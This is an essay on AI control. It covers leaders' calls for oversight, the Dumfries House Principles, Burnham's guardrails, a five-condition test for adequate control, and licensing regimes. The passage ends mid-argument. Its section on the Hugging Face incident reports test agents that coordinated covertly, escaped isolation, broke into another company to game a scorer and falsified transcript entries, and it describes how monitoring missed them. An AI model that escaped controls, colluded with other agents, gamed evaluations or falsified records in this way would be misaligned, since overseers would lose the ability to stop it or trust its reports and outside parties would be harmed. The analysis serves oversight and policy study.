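# Means of control over advanced AI: what heads of state and government have called for, and what adequate oversight would require

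## What heads of state and government have asked for

Means of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the powers, rules, techniques and institutions that let people direct, limit or stop AI systems, or the companies that build them. Researchers have debated these means for years, and heads of state and government began joining the debate in 2023. At first these leaders treated loss of control as a remote possibility for experts to study, but by late 2026 they treated it as an urgent matter for international agreement. Most have asked that people stay in charge of AI, but few have described how they would ensure this.

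The argument is mainly about frontier models, the small number of general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model's developer is the company or body that trains it. Training means running huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusting the numbers inside it until its output improves. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, including a thief who copies them. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it after release.

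Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. A model with a trillion weights (10¹²) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) would therefore need about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The number is useful to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

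An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal, to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. While a chatbot may suggest code for a person to try, an agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. If agents did all the work of an AI laboratory, each model could help make a better one, and the process could continue without the people who now check the work along the way. Some expect this to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

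### The King at Dumfries House

On 17 September 2026 King Charles III received AI executives at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), the guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind; Sarah Friar, finance chief of OpenAI; and Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. A representative from Anthropic and an adviser to the Pope also attended, according to O'Sullivan's *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (2026).

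The King praised what AI was already doing for medicine. He then turned to the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands" and asked, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" He did not answer the question, which some headlines printed without its question mark.

The King's speech raised two worries. One was that AI could fall into the wrong hands, a problem of misuse that a government might partly address by guarding model weights or screening customers. He also told the executives that people wanted reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *We will not lose control of our destiny*). Guarding the weights would do little about this second worry if the system stopped obeying the developer guarding them.

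It would be unfair to expect a policy from King Charles, because by convention a British monarch stays out of political argument. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reports that a royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views. But he could bring people together and keep raising the subject, as he had for three years. He told the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, that countries must work together on AI's "significant risks", according to Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit*. Two years later he handed Huang a copy of that speech at a prize ceremony, according to Huang's account in the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*.

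About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part at Dumfries House, and the executives made no public commitment to change anything, Stan reported. Huang's reply came closest to naming a means of control. He advised that a company whose product falls short on safety should "hold it back and keep engineering", which leaves the decision with each company. Other executives had gone further that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay in favour of deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had said they agreed, according to *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026).

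### The Dumfries House Principles

The meeting produced a text, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, worked out with the participants in confidential talks. The foundation published it on 4 December 2026, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with figures from government, universities and charities.

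Constantin (2026) summarises the ten Dumfries House Principles in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They describe AI as an essential engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment, and they recommend caution at the frontier. They also say that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that power over it should be accountable. Others cover work, education and sharing benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation states in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

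Press reports give different versions of the principle closest to the King's question. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports it as requiring that humans always be in control of the technology because the "stakes are ultimate". Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the heading as "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", and both Constantin and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describe it in terms of accountability or responsibility.

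A promise of accountability is weaker than a promise of control. A minister may have to answer for a rail crash that no minister could have stopped, and a company could likewise accept full responsibility for a model's actions without being able to stop them.

Thesis9, relaying Politico, describes one of the text's practical suggestions, which is that anyone who faces a grave decision in which AI played a part, whether in health, justice, education or security, should have a human being to appeal to. This means of control would be useful to a patient or a defendant, but it would not help anyone stop a frontier model. The most concrete remarks on that came from Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who was among those welcoming the text. He said that engineers would have to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, test and monitor systems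 as they change, and be equipped to intervene when things go wrong.

The Principles are voluntary, and no organization checks whether companies follow them. Thesis9 argues that they may still be useful because campaigners and regulators can cite them against a company that breaks them. That may be right, but embarrassing a company works best when outsiders can see what it does. The King seemed aware that the Principles fall short. At the Palace he hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" and said there was "little time to lose".

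### Burnham's four guardrails

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had gone further four days earlier, on 30 November. He told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister on policy, that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". His reason was recursive self-improvement. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had written to him about the growing risks. He concluded that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

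Burnham asked for international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office (2026) set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Transparency: developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
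4. AI for good: the public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails specify means of control, namely disclosure, incident reports and outside checks. The fourth describes a desired result but no means of achieving it. The first is the most important, and it requires three separate things. A developer would have to make a model that follows its users' or makers' intentions, somebody would have to notice when it did not, and somebody would need both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Progress on one need not bring progress on the others. For example, an inspector may notice a failure but have no authority to do more than report it.

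Burnham wants to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants leaders to sign it at a summit that November, and it would include human control "at every level" of AI development, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

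At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to cover both AI's opportunities and its safety. He also opened AISI's expertise to other countries. He promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 summit in Miami, which is due to open on 14 December 2026, two weeks after his speech.

Developers' participation is voluntary so far. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The firmest legal duties in his announcement come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, bring data centres into scope and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures are sensible after an attack on Britain's welfare department that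 Burnham said AI tools had enabled. But the bill, as he presented it, is about protecting organisations from attack, and it would not specify when a developer must stop training a frontier model.

### Three years of summits

Burnham's alarm is new for a British prime minister, though many of his proposals are not. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that humanity could "lose control of AI completely" in the most unlikely but extreme cases, though he added that people need not lose sleep over it yet. He also objected to developers "marking their own homework" and founded the institute that is now AISI so that government could examine models itself.

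Sunak chose to hold off on new laws, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. There was a fair case for waiting in 2023. The result was an institute that could study the models companies gave it access to, but had no power of its own to forbid any of them.

A week after that speech, the first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration. They recognised that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not stay below them. This is probably the strongest promise made at any of the summits, although each company sets its own thresholds and judges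 whether it has crossed them. Much of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was about investment and access. The United States and Britain declined to sign its statement, and the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. India, which hosted the summit in New Delhi in February 2026, named it the AI Impact Summit and stressed development and wider access to the technology.

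### Other leaders

Outside the summits, some leaders have called for a specific means of control, usually a treaty or a new international body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who is not a head of state, told the Security Council in July 2023 that he favoured a new UN body for AI. He also wanted a binding ban, by 2026, on weapons that kill without human control. Gioino reported that by September 2026 Guterres was warning that AI development requires global coordination. In his message for the World Day of Peace of January 2024, Pope Francis, as head of the Holy See, asked for a binding treaty on the development and use of AI. The Straits Times counts his successor, Pope Leo, among the prominent figures now warning of AI's risks.

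Leaders of poorer countries have often been concerned instead with who controls AI, complaining that a few companies in a few countries hold the technology. At the UN General Assembly in September 2024, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for intergovernmental governance of AI with a seat for every state. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used the Paris summit to ask for common governance and standards, and for access for the global South. China's president, Xi Jinping, has promoted a world organisation for AI cooperation. In a declaration at Kigali in April 2025, African governments put much of their emphasis on computing power, skills and a fund of 60 billion dollars. These requests concern who would run any system of control, so an agreement written by the richest countries alone would not satisfy them, however well it worked.

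| Who | When | Request | Means named |
|---|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN | July 2023 | International governance of AI; human control over lethal weapons | A UN body; a binding ban on some weapons |
| Rishi Sunak, Britain | October 2023 | Shared understanding of risk; systems that are safe before release | A testing institute; a global expert panel |
| Pope Francis, Holy See | For January 2024 | Regulation of how AI is developed and used | A binding treaty, contents left open |
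| Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil | September 2024 | A say for every state | Intergovernmental governance, form left open |
| Narendra Modi, India | February 2025 | Common governance and wider access | Shared standards, contents left open |
| African governments, Kigali | April 2025 | A larger African share in AI | A fund, computing power and training |
| King Charles III, Britain | September 2026 | "Sufficient means of control" | None |
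| Andy Burnham, Britain | November 2026 | Human control at every level of development | Incident reports, independent checks, standards |

### What the requests leave open

The leaders who asked for a treaty mostly did not say what it should commit states to do. Burnham has specified more than the others, but his proposals are also clearly incomplete.

Suppose a developer has a frontier model design its own successor inside the company before any public release, which is a form of internal deployment, and the agents begin to work faster than staff can check them. This is close to the situation that worries Burnham. Under his first guardrail somebody ought to notice and step in, but he has not said who. It might be the developer's own safety team, which answers to the people who want the new model finished. AISI might have the skill, but it would first need to know that the work was going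 on. The government with legal power over the company would probably be American or Chinese, since most frontier developers are. Burnham also has not said what evidence would be enough to act on, or whether stepping in would mean a fine, an order to pause the work or switching off the machines.

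## What control means and when it is adequate

Burnham's first guardrail leaves so much unspecified partly because "control of AI" could mean that engineers can stop a model, that a government can stop the engineers, or that governments can hold one another to a limit. Each requires different tools, and a country could do one very well and fail at the others.

### Who controls whom

To control something is to be able to direct, limit or stop it when one chooses. People can have this ability without using it. A long period of good behaviour by an AI system is poor evidence that they have it, because they may not discover that they lack control until they try to use it, just as a driver may not discover that the brakes have failed until he tries to stop.

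An operator controls a system by instructing it, restricting what it can access and switching it off. The operator of a frontier model is usually its developer, but a bank that runs an AI agent on its own computers is also an operator. A state controls a developer if it can find out what the company is doing and make it change what it does. States control one another much more loosely, through agreements, inspections and the threat of retaliation.

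Control at one level does not guarantee control at another. If a developer's model does exactly what the staff want, but the country has no law governing such models, the developer has control and the state has almost none. If two governments have firm legal power over their own companies, and each uses it to push its companies to outpace the other's, neither government can slow the other down. Even if the two agreed to cap training compute and kept to the agreement, a developer well below the cap could still lose track of what its own agents were doing.

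### Safety, alignment and oversight

People often say "control" when they mean safety. A system is safe if it is unlikely to do serious harm, which has little to do with whether anyone is in charge of it. A chess program is harmless even if nobody is watching it, and a guided missile that responds correctly to every command may still be very dangerous.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its makers or users want. If a model were perfectly aligned, people would seldom need to stop it. But developers have no reliable way to confirm that a model is aligned, so it makes sense to have a way to stop it in case it is not. Oversight means watching and checking, which a person can do without the power to intervene.

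### Meaningful human control

Much of the careful thinking about human control of machines has been about weapons. If an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, there might be nobody a court could fairly blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The proposed answer was "meaningful human control", the principle that people rather than computers should remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase with two conditions.

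Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A landmine fails this condition badly because it responds to weight but not to anything else that might matter to the soldier who laid it, such as whether the person stepping on it is a child. Their tracing condition requires that it always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human being in the chain of design and operation.

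Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An automatic braking system could meet both even though it acts faster than any driver. Human approval does not guarantee that they are met, since a weapon could fail even if a tired officer approved each shot. For frontier models, though, tracking is hard to establish. Engineers can read the rules they wrote for a braking system, but a frontier model's behaviour comes from training, and testers learn how it responds to reasons mostly by watching what it does. Tracing is easier to satisfy but, like accountability in the Dumfries House Principles, it does not ensure that anyone could have prevented the harm.

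Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out more practical requirements for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of trouble, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

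Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on human overseers and compares them with research showing that people often accept bad recommendations from algorithms and are often wrong when they override them. Green argues that such policies can do harm because a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and takes the blame for its failures. He would require an agency to show that the proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

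Much of this evidence concerns officials who receive a score or forecast about a person and cannot know at the time whether it is right. Someone reviewing an AI agent's code is better placed, since they can run it and see what happens. But Green's main point still applies, which is that a law can give a person the right to overrule a machine without helping them know when to use it.

### Five conditions

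Taken together, these sources suggest a test. Control is adequate when the people in charge meet all five of these conditions:

1. **See.** They receive accurate information about what the system or the developer is doing, including things that nobody chose to report.
2. **Judge.** They have the knowledge, the time and the independence to tell whether it is acceptable.
3. **Act.** They have both the authority and the practical means to change or stop it.
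4. **Act in time.** They can do all of this before serious harm is done.
5. **Be held to account.** Identifiable people must explain what they did, or failed to do, to somebody who can impose consequences.

Article 14 covers seeing and acting fairly well. It also requires judgement, but Green's evidence is a reason to test for that separately instead of assuming that overseers have it. Accountability builds on the tracing condition and adds that somebody must be able to demand the explanation. Accountability also matters because people who meet the other four conditions have a great deal of power that they could misuse.

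Tracking is not listed separately because it describes the system, while the five conditions describe the people in charge of it. The more confident people can reasonably be that a model responds to the right reasons, the less closely they need to watch it.

The condition about time needs the most care. Let *D* be the time it takes to detect a problem, *J* the time to judge it, *A* the time for an order to take effect, and *T* the time from the start of the problem until serious harm. Control is in time only if

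*D* + *J* + *A* < *T*.

Faster AI agents shrink *T*. A committee that meets monthly might meet often enough to supervise a slow programme of human research, but not to supervise agents that finish the same work over a weekend.

### Trying the conditions out

Suppose an official must approve every action an AI agent takes, and the agent proposes a thousand a day. The official sees every action, can refuse any of them, and is never too late, because nothing happens without approval. But an eight-hour day without breaks leaves only 28.8 seconds for each action. If a proper check takes five minutes, the official can check 96 actions a day and must approve the other 904 without one. More legal power would not help, because the official lacks the time to judge them.

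One remedy would be to have a second AI system pick out the 40 most suspicious actions, so that the official could spend twelve minutes on each and examine it properly. But the second system would then decide which actions a human looks at, and it might miss a harmful plan made up of many steps that look harmless individually.

A regulator might have the power to order any developer to stop training a model, but learn of a training run only a month after it has finished. However good its inspectors were, it would be too late to stop the training. The regulator could still forbid release, which would help, but the developer could already use the model weights internally and a thief could copy them. To use its power in time, the regulator needs a rule requiring developers to report training runs before they begin.

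Finally, a government could own an AI company outright, with staff who obey every order, and still be unable to shut down the company's model. If the model's agents had spread to computers the staff did not know about, the staff could respond to a minister's shutdown order by switching off every machine on their list, and the agents would keep running elsewhere. The government's complete control of the company would achieve very little, because the government would depend on the staff to reach the model, and the staff could not control it. Nationalising AI developers would not by itself solve this problem.

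### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for several days. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. Many of the agents found ways to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

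Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

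Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so breaking into another company's systems gained them nothing. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

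Several people noticed parts of this, some of them well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the 5 July incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced the activity to ExploitGym agents | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
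| 5 July | OpenAI staff investigating an outage found that somebody had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Shut the agents out, and went public on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents inside its own systems | Began stopping the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

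OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The company had tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts, but it was not running them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No agent alerted a human either, although Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but anyone who relies on such records to see what agents are doing has reason to worry.

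The failure of judgement on 27 June is more striking. The on-call staff had largely worked out what was going on, including the use of a message board, but they underestimated how serious it was and advised that the test could continue. This differs from the errors Green describes, since no algorithm had told them that all was well. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. But stopping that test might not have prevented the July attack, because agents had made a new message board by 8 July, after the service was rebuilt on 6 July and the first board was wiped out.

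Hugging Face did better at seeing and judging, despite knowing much less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company spotted the intrusion with the help of AI and used AI again to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial frontier models for the sorting, but their safety guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model. It still did not know whose agents it had been fighting, so it could secure its own systems but could not ask the operator to switch the agents off.

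OpenAI had the power to act. Once its staff understood the problem, they stopped the tests and removed the agents' access, and by 25 July they had halted all training and use of the research model. It was less clear who was entitled to use that power. OpenAI's promised reforms include clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

All of this came too late for Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and were extracting confidential data from Hugging Face's servers by the early morning of 11 July, so *T* was a little over three days. *D*, counted up to the alert on 19 July, was about eleven days. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, when the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of about one every eleven seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30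 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was.

The incident also shows that tracing can be easy even when tracking fails. Tracing is easy because people at OpenAI chose to run the test, configured it and approved its restart. The agents' reasoning makes it unusually clear that tracking failed. Many noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part, but most carried on. One recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but this did not change what it did. It reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

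OpenAI's record on accountability is mixed. It published a long account of its own failures, invited the outside investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it also set the dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from what they published. The seven questions the two sides agreed on did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out deception by the model. The details therefore call for some caution, though the main facts also appear in OpenAI's account. California has since sued the company over the incident.

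OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. If on-call staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, *D* + *J* + *A* would have been well below *T*. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different. The 30-minute rule still seems a clear improvement. The test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop, and the rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure.

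OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. This would make *J* and *A* very short, which may be the only way to keep up with agents that act every few seconds. People would then have to decide in advance what should trigger a shutdown, and find out afterwards whether they had chosen well.

These reforms all concern OpenAI's control of its own systems. OpenAI itself decided to run the tests, resume them in July and finally stop them, and the new rules are its own. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, so a law that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered it.

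## Licensing before training or release

Licensing is the usual proposal for a law that takes effect before release. It forbids an activity until an authority permits it, whereas most regulation lets a company carry on until somebody objects.

### Notification, registration, approval and licence

Much of what people call licensing is weaker than a requirement for prior approval. Under a notification rule, for example, a developer must tell an authority what it is doing but may then go ahead. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office, according to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026).

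New York opened a registration portal for AI developers in November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a violation can cost $1 million, or $3 million if repeated. Registration identifies developers to the state but does not require them to ask it whether a model is safe enough to build.

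Under model approval, which is licensing in the full sense, an authority examines each model and decides whether the developer may use or release it, much as a drug regulator does for each medicine. A developer's licence covers the company instead, as a banking licence does. The authority would check how the company guards its model weights, who monitors its agents and whether anyone can stop a run. The company could then train any number of models as long as it met the conditions.

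Any of these rules could apply at three points in a model's life.

| Point | What an authority could examine | What a refusal could prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security, the developer's record | A dangerous model being built | There is no model to test |
| Before internal deployment | An early or finished model, and the conditions in which staff will test and use it | Agents escaping; unchecked recursive self-improvement | The authority must see into private research |
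| Before release | The finished model with its safeguards | Misuse by customers; publication of the weights | The developer may have used it for months already |

A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so an authority deciding whether to permit training has to judge mostly the developer. Before permitting internal deployment, the authority would want test results, but testing can itself be dangerous, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test. The developer would therefore need permission to run dangerous tests, with conditions on how it isolates and monitors them, before it could gather the evidence needed for any further permission.

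### The American order and GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

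On paper, this is a form of voluntary notification. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also stated on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 for everyone two weeks later, but at the government's request it gave the model to only about 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described these as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) made the stronger claim that the government had approved each one. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation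 did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. News that the government had cleared a broad release came on 8 July, twelve days after the limited launch.

No statute forbade OpenAI to release the model, and the company described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the government was acting as a licensing authority because it was deciding what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

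Conner's description seems right about the effect on companies. But the system lacked most of what makes licensing tolerable to applicants, such as a known standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. The government held back GPT-5.6 and then cleared it before finishing the framework, which it completed in August and has kept secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. OpenAI accepted the delay but objected to making such a process the long-term default, and asked for a repeatable one.

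What happened on 8 July, the day of the clearance, suggests that a check before release is not enough. That same day, OpenAI's test agents reached the internet on their way to Hugging Face, and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the model that officials had just examined. The officials were deciding whether customers could have the model, and no part of the American system required OpenAI to get permission for its own tests.

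### China and India

China has the most established system for approving AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The official term is closer to "filing" than "licence", but in practice the company launches only after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts the filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

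A Chinese technical standard of early 2024 sets numerical targets for AI companies. They have to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. So it is possible to review hundreds of AI services against a numerical standard, although this one largely covers what a chatbot may say. Counting refusals on banned political topics is much easier than finding out whether an agent would break out of a test. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, which leaves the same gap as the American system.

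India tried a much vaguer approach on 1 March 2024, when its technology ministry advised internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not explain how much testing was enough or how the ministry would judge an application. Founders and investors complained, and a minister said it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer asked platforms to get permission but still asked them to label unreliable output. The episode is a poor test of licensing, since the ministry had set up almost nothing that a licensing system needs, but it does show the risk of announcing a permission requirement before working out the criteria.

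### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines. In the United States, a company needs the agreement of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) twice. Before testing a new drug on people, it submits its plans and may begin after 30 days if the agency has not objected. After the trials, which usually take years, it applies to sell the drug, and the agency normally aims to decide in about ten months.

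The 30-day rule looks useful for AI because it covers dangerous experiments as well as products, and because it limits how long an official can delay an application. The later stage is harder to copy. A drug that worked in thousands of patients will probably work about as well in the next thousand, but a model's effects depend on the tools and instructions people give it after release. A ten-month review would also be much too slow for frontier models, because the developer would probably replace the model before the review ended.

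The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves an aircraft's design, approves the factory that builds it and certifies each aircraft. A prototype can fly earlier under an experimental certificate, which limits where it may go and who may be on board. A permit to test a frontier model with its safeguards off could work roughly like an experimental certificate.

But aviation also shows the danger of letting a company help certify its own product. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. AI regulators would rely on developers' knowledge at least as heavily, as the trip by OpenAI's experts to Washington suggests.

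### The argument for licensing

Advocates of licensing argue that some harms from frontier models cannot be undone, that some occur before a model is released, and that the threat of liability will not deter developers enough. If all three claims are true, someone needs the power to refuse permission before a model is trained or released. People dispute each part of this argument.

Publishing model weights is the clearest case of an irreversible step, because the developer then loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The obvious objection to licensing is that an American licence would not bind a Chinese developer, whose open-weight models Americans could still download. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that limits on release could slow American companies and let their Chinese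 rivals win.

This objection shows that one country's licence would not be enough, but a licence could still be useful. An open-weight release can only be prevented before publication, and a government can at least prevent its own companies' most dangerous releases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and argues that any US system for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

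After the events of July 2026, it is hard to deny that some harms arise before release. But requiring approval at that stage would cause delays. Developers run experiments constantly, and an office that had to approve each one would either halt research or stop reading the applications. Delays also harm people who need the tools. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 process kept its best tools from users including those who defend computer networks, and Hugging Face's staff did rely on AI to work out what had attacked them.

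A developer's licence would avoid most of this, because the company would need permission for its way of working, not for each training run. Approval of individual models could have a time limit like the FDA's 30 days. The limit would protect companies from delays, but an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through by failing to review it in time. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained to Politico that the Trump administration had hired none of the experts the work requires, according to PYMNTS.

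The claim about deterrence rests on some simple economics. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared safety rules with lawsuits, and argued that lawsuits deter too little when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do or would have a good chance of never being sued successfully. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster, *H* the harm it would do, *W* the company's total wealth and *q* the chance that victims win in court. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, but the company expects to pay only

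*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*).

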